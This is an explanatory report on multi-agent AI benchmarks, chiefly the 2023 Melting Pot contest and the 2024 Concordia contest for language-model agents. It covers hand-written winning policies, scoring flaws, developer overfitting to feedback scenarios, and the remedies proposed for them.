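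The researchers used all 30 official scenarios from four games, with five episodes per scenario. The prompts did not reveal the bots' strategies. The table averages the published returns over each game's scenarios. Reflexion, another agent built on a language model, reviews its own past actions but doesn't test theories about other players. The PPO agents trained in groups. OPRE's scores come from Agapiou and colleagues.

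| Game | Scenarios | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with Scissors, two players | 9 | 44.9 | 16.7 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Running with Scissors, eight players | 8 | 14.3 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cooking, asymmetric kitchen | 3 | 518.0 | 364.5 | 110.0 | 40.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two players | 10 | 40.8 | 37.7 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

In two-player Running with Scissors, Hypothetical Minds beat every bot on average, including one that always counters the agent's previous choice. Its rewards were near zero or negative while it was still testing descriptions of the bot's strategy, and rose sharply around when one passed the threshold. In a simpler version that didn't keep scores for its descriptions, the language model guessed the right strategy only some of the time.

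OPRE did better than Hypothetical Minds in Prisoner's Dilemma, though apparently not because it understood its partners better. Against a bot that always defects, where the best reply is to defect, OPRE earned 34.5 and Hypothetical Minds 21.9. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collects resources more efficiently, while their agent often crosses the map for resources it could have found nearby. Against a tit-for-tat bot, where the better strategy is to keep cooperating, Hypothetical Minds earned 52.5 and OPRE 37.4.

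The comparison with trained agents is uneven because each side had advantages. PPO and OPRE had to learn the rules from experience, in OPRE's case over a billion steps, and OPRE saw only pictures. Hypothetical Minds received the rules in its prompts and its surroundings as text, but it had never played the games. An episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10 and took 45 minutes with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The results depend heavily on the language model, as GPT-4 did much better than the two weaker models the researchers tried.

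Scores for RPM, BiDist and Hypothetical Minds can't be combined into a ranking, because the studies used different games, scenarios and scales. A public contest in 2023 put all its entries through the same tests, but researchers still choose their own parts of the suite. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested a new method in a two-player version of Coop Mining, with three official bots held out of training. The method did better than the others in the comparison, but the paper cautions against comparing this result directly with its scores in two cooking games, which used a different kind of partner.

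## The Melting Pot contest: how hand-written policies won

The team that won the Melting Pot contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference wrote a set of rules for each game by hand and improved them by trial and error, without training any agents. The organisers' paper, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), reports that more than 600 people took part and examines why the ranking did not reward the cooperation the organisers had hoped for. An agent cannot learn scenarios that are kept out of training, but its developers can still learn about them, and the contest gave them several chances to do so.

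### From 22 public scenarios to 51 hidden ones

The contest used four games: Clean Up, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries of different colours, and the most common colour ripens faster. In Territory, nine players claim walls, and they can break into each other's rooms or use a beam to remove a player from the game permanently.

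| Phase | Scenarios | What teams received | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Code, details of the bots, scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | Scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | Final ranking | Up to 80 | 23 | 8 |

The practice phase lasted ten days, and teams could submit two entries a day. Each team could therefore get up to 20 scores on the 12 hidden scenarios and revise its agents after each one. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier entries, and the best of them counted. The final set included the 12 practice scenarios, so teams had already received feedback on almost a quarter of it.

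The contest scored entries on Agapiou and colleagues' scale, which puts the worst baseline at 0 and the best at 1, though entries could score below 0 or above 1. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, averaged these scores within each game and then across the four games. It also told teams that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final ones, so the final was a mild test of generalisation.

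The final ranking wasn't due to luck. The teams' confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers left out the best and worst quarters of episodes.

### The winner's rules

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the rules that the winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote for each game. The rules for Territory are the most elaborate. At the start, each agent turns and fires its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and it identifies neighbours that do the same as teammates and the rest as bots. An agent can typically see only four of the eight other players at this point, so two teammates that meet later fire the beam again to identify themselves. Teammates use the beam only for identification, so a player that fires it more than eight times must be a bot.

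The agents then head for the nearest wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a bot. They find a shortest route with breadth-first search, which checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. They treat squares that a bot could hit as obstacles. A bot that has just fired must wait before it can fire again, and the agents take advantage of this delay. From step 70, they break through walls to claim more territory.

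In Clean Up, the agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode. One cleaner switches to eating if it has recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other waits until it has seen three. Both cleaners return to cleaning when they run out of apples. These rules suit bots that clean only when others do. In one scenario, focal agents that had lined up this way got a bot to start cleaning, then ate apples and left the cleaning to it.

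The rules for the other two games are simpler. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent eats the nearest ripe berry. If it can't see one, it turns the nearest non-red berry red, and it attacks any green player within range. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent collects red resources if it can see any and green ones otherwise. Once it has two of the same colour, it confronts the nearest player. Red stands for defection in this game, so the agents usually defect, even against bots that retaliate permanently.

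The signals in Territory are a private convention like those self-play agents form by accident, except that the designers created this one deliberately. The signals work because the same team supplies all the focal players. Trivedi and colleagues had not expected entries to exploit the difference between focal players and bots, because they had been thinking of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

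### Entries that learned

The appendix describes the methods of four other leading teams. One, monkey_king, also wrote rules by hand. Its Clean Up agents lined up too, then divided the work according to how many teammates they could count. The other three teams trained neural networks.

MeltingTeam trained actor-critic agents that shared their weights and used PopArt, the component that Agapiou and colleagues had credited with much of their best agent's success. At the start of each episode, each agent took on a random "persona" that rewarded it for either helping or harming the group. The team also tried training with bots from the public scenarios, but this slowed training and didn't help much. Giving the critic a full view of the game also slowed training, with no clear gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with teammates and defect against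 bots, but it found the two too hard to distinguish using images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

The Tess-v1 team trained its agents with PPO and designed new rewards for every game. In Clean Up, for example, whenever any player ate an apple, players who had cleaned in the previous ten steps also received a reward. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents that trained only with each other all learned to plant red berries. With no other colours left to attack, they unlearned attacking, so the team had to add players that acted at random.

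A team called rookie trained its agents to maximise the sum of their rewards and combined what they learned with hand-written strategies. One strategy was for teammates to turn blue so they could recognise each other. The team mixed up the codes for red and blue, noticed only on the last day, and blamed this mistake for its poor result in Allelopathic Harvest.

All three teams adapted rewards or strategies to individual games, so designers' knowledge shaped the learned entries too. But a policy written entirely by hand was easier to correct. If an agent kept walking into a bot's line of fire, its designers could add a rule against it without retraining. Trivedi and colleagues think this quick cycle of testing and correction largely explains the winner's success, and that trained agents might have done better if the games had been harder to understand.

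Suárez, Choe and colleagues (2025) report on another contest from that year in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*. Entrants trained policies to handle unseen tasks, maps and opponents, and the best solution scored four times as high as the baseline. Learning was more successful there than in the Melting Pot contest, but the two contests differed in too many ways to show why.

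### High scores at the bots' expense

The organisers wanted agents that achieve their goals in ways that also benefit the group. But the ranking counted only the focal players' returns, which can rise while the group's total return falls. Suppose two focal agents and one bot share a territory and earn 10 each. If the agents eliminate the bot at the start, they might earn 14 each. The focal score rises from 10 to 14, while the group's total falls from 30 to 28.

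The organisers saw this kind of behaviour in recordings. In one episode of Territory, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then divided the space between them. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was worse for hand-written policies than for learned ones.

The top two teams also owed their rank to a few games and did very badly in others. Averaging allows this because scores have no upper limit. Suppose team A scores 2.6, 2.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in the four games, team B scores 1.2 in each, and eight other teams score 1.0 in each. Team A wins with an average of 1.35, although it comes last in half the games.

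Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to infer which social abilities lay behind the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these demands and modelled an entry's expected score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as a product:

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

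If a scenario makes demand j, λⱼ is the entry's estimated ability to meet it. Otherwise, λⱼ is a base rate shared by all absent demands. The table applies this formula to the published estimates for one of the winning team's entries and one from a lower-ranked team.

| | Base rate | Reciprocity | Expected score with no demands | Expected score if only reciprocity is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
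| Winning team | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Lower-ranked team | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The winning team's entry did better when a scenario made none of the seven demands and worse when a scenario required reciprocity. More generally, higher-ranked entries, including several that had learned, had higher base rates. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help.

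The estimates can't show that any team aimed for this. They also don't separate an ability such as reciprocity from skill at particular games. In the public set, bots that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma, so a low reciprocity estimate could mean that an entry plays one of those games badly. The winning team's entry had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma among the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues analysed.

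### How designers overfit

A designer who repeatedly submits an agent and revises it based on its score is running a slow form of training. If the scores come from test scenarios, information about the test gets into the agent through the designer's choices, even if the agent never plays those scenarios during training.

Some of the resulting error is luck. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that make no real difference, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 scores will then be about 0.09 too high on average. This advantage disappears in the final, which uses new episodes. But a change that suits the particular practice scenarios, adding 0.2 to the score in each of the 12 and nothing elsewhere, would still raise the final average by about 0.05.

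Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse the problem mathematically for contests in which teams submit predictions. Suppose a team prepares k entries before seeing any scores, and each score is an average over n independent test cases, with results between 0 and 1. Then

P(some score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For 20 entries and 12 test cases, this guarantees with 95% probability only that every score is within 0.53 of its true value. For 51 test cases, the figure is 0.26. Real errors are usually much smaller than these worst-case limits, but a dozen scenarios can guarantee little.

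The formula no longer applies once a team uses earlier scores to design later entries. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error then grows with √k, whereas for entries prepared in advance it grows only with √(log k). Going from 10 entries to 1,000 multiplies the possible error by 10 in the first case and by about 1.7 in the second. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so a team can't learn from small random differences. In the Melting Pot contest, the Ladder would have hidden lucky improvements but not a change that really improved results on the 12 practice scenarios.

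A simpler safeguard is to use different tests for feedback and for the final ranking. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains why the designers of a well-known set of abstract puzzles adopted it: four contests had reused the same 100 hidden puzzles and given entrants about 10,000 scores on them. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed separate sets, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the result, 120 puzzles for feedback and another 120 for the final score. The Melting Pot organisers could have done the same by leaving the 12 practice scenarios out of the final.

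Repeated feedback often does less harm than the theory allows. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites research on the contest site Kaggle, where rankings on public leaderboards closely matched those on private data. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the one real contest they analysed. In the Melting Pot contest, eight teams beat the best baseline in both the practice phase and the final, so performance did not obviously collapse on the 39 new scenarios.

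Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the new scenarios resembled the old ones more than intended, which would make that result less reassuring. Teams had the code for the public bots. A rule written to exploit one of them would also work on a hidden bot of the same type, so a narrow rule could still earn a good final score. CoinRun had the same weakness when the coin was always at the right-hand end.

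### What the proposed remedies would fix

Trivedi and colleagues suggest ranking teams separately in each game and averaging the ranks. In the invented example, team A would come first in two games and last of ten in the others, for an average rank of 5.5. Team B would average 1.5 and win. This would stop a team from winning through exceptional results in a few games, but a team's agents could still mistreat the bots in every game.

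Reporting the bots' returns, or the total for all players, would expose that mistreatment. Teams could tune hand-written rules to these measures too, but the rules would then have to benefit the bots as well. More varied final scenarios would resemble the public ones less, so rules that fit only familiar bots would start to fail.

Tešić and colleagues recommend better labels for the abilities each scenario requires. Some of the 16 original labels always appeared together, so no analysis could separate the abilities they stood for, and others applied to only a few scenarios. Better labels would make it easier to see why the winner won, but they would not change the result. None of these proposals would remove the practice scenarios from the final.

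### Concordia: the same protocol with language models

Many of the same organisers ran a successor contest in 2024 for agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. In Concordia, players state in words what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The five settings include merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike and villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

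An agent's policy has the form

π(o) = LLM(f(o))

where o is what the agent has observed and f is code that prepares the prompts, stores memories and does calculations. Teams wrote only f. Every agent in the official tests used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team couldn't win by paying for a stronger one.

For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. Unlike in the Melting Pot contest, all feedback before the final submission came from public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, place, number of players and bots but kept the same five settings. Smith and colleagues also rescaled each score using the scenario's lowest and highest possible scores, which avoids the distortion caused by weak baselines.

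The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The average score was 0.426 out of 1. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a 2025 post by one of the organisers, 15 entries beat the highest baseline. Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than their baseline, the "rational agent". Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

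The official ranking used Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often one agent does better than another. The five best entries and the baseline then played with each other in a final round. Ratings from the two rounds aren't directly comparable because each round had a different set of agents, but the order within each round is informative.

| Agent | Elo on held-out scenarios | Elo in the final round |
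|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |

MegaMind had the highest rating on the held-out scenarios and the lowest in the final round. Three other ranking methods placed it fourth in the final and the baseline last, but all four methods agreed on the top three. A good result with the organisers' bots therefore did not reliably predict how an agent would do with other teams' agents.

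Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, though they don't give paired scores that would show by how much. Like the winner, some other teams tried to recognise copies of their own agent. Two of them, Sherlock and Secret AIgent, came 23rd and 20th out of 26.

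The Concordia contest compares ways of designing an agent around a fixed language model, so it provides no evidence about options learned by reinforcement. MegaMind resembles OPRE in choosing between several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, but its experts all relied on the same unchanged language model, whereas OPRE learned its options from rewards over many games. The scores are also a poor guide to current language models, since Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024.
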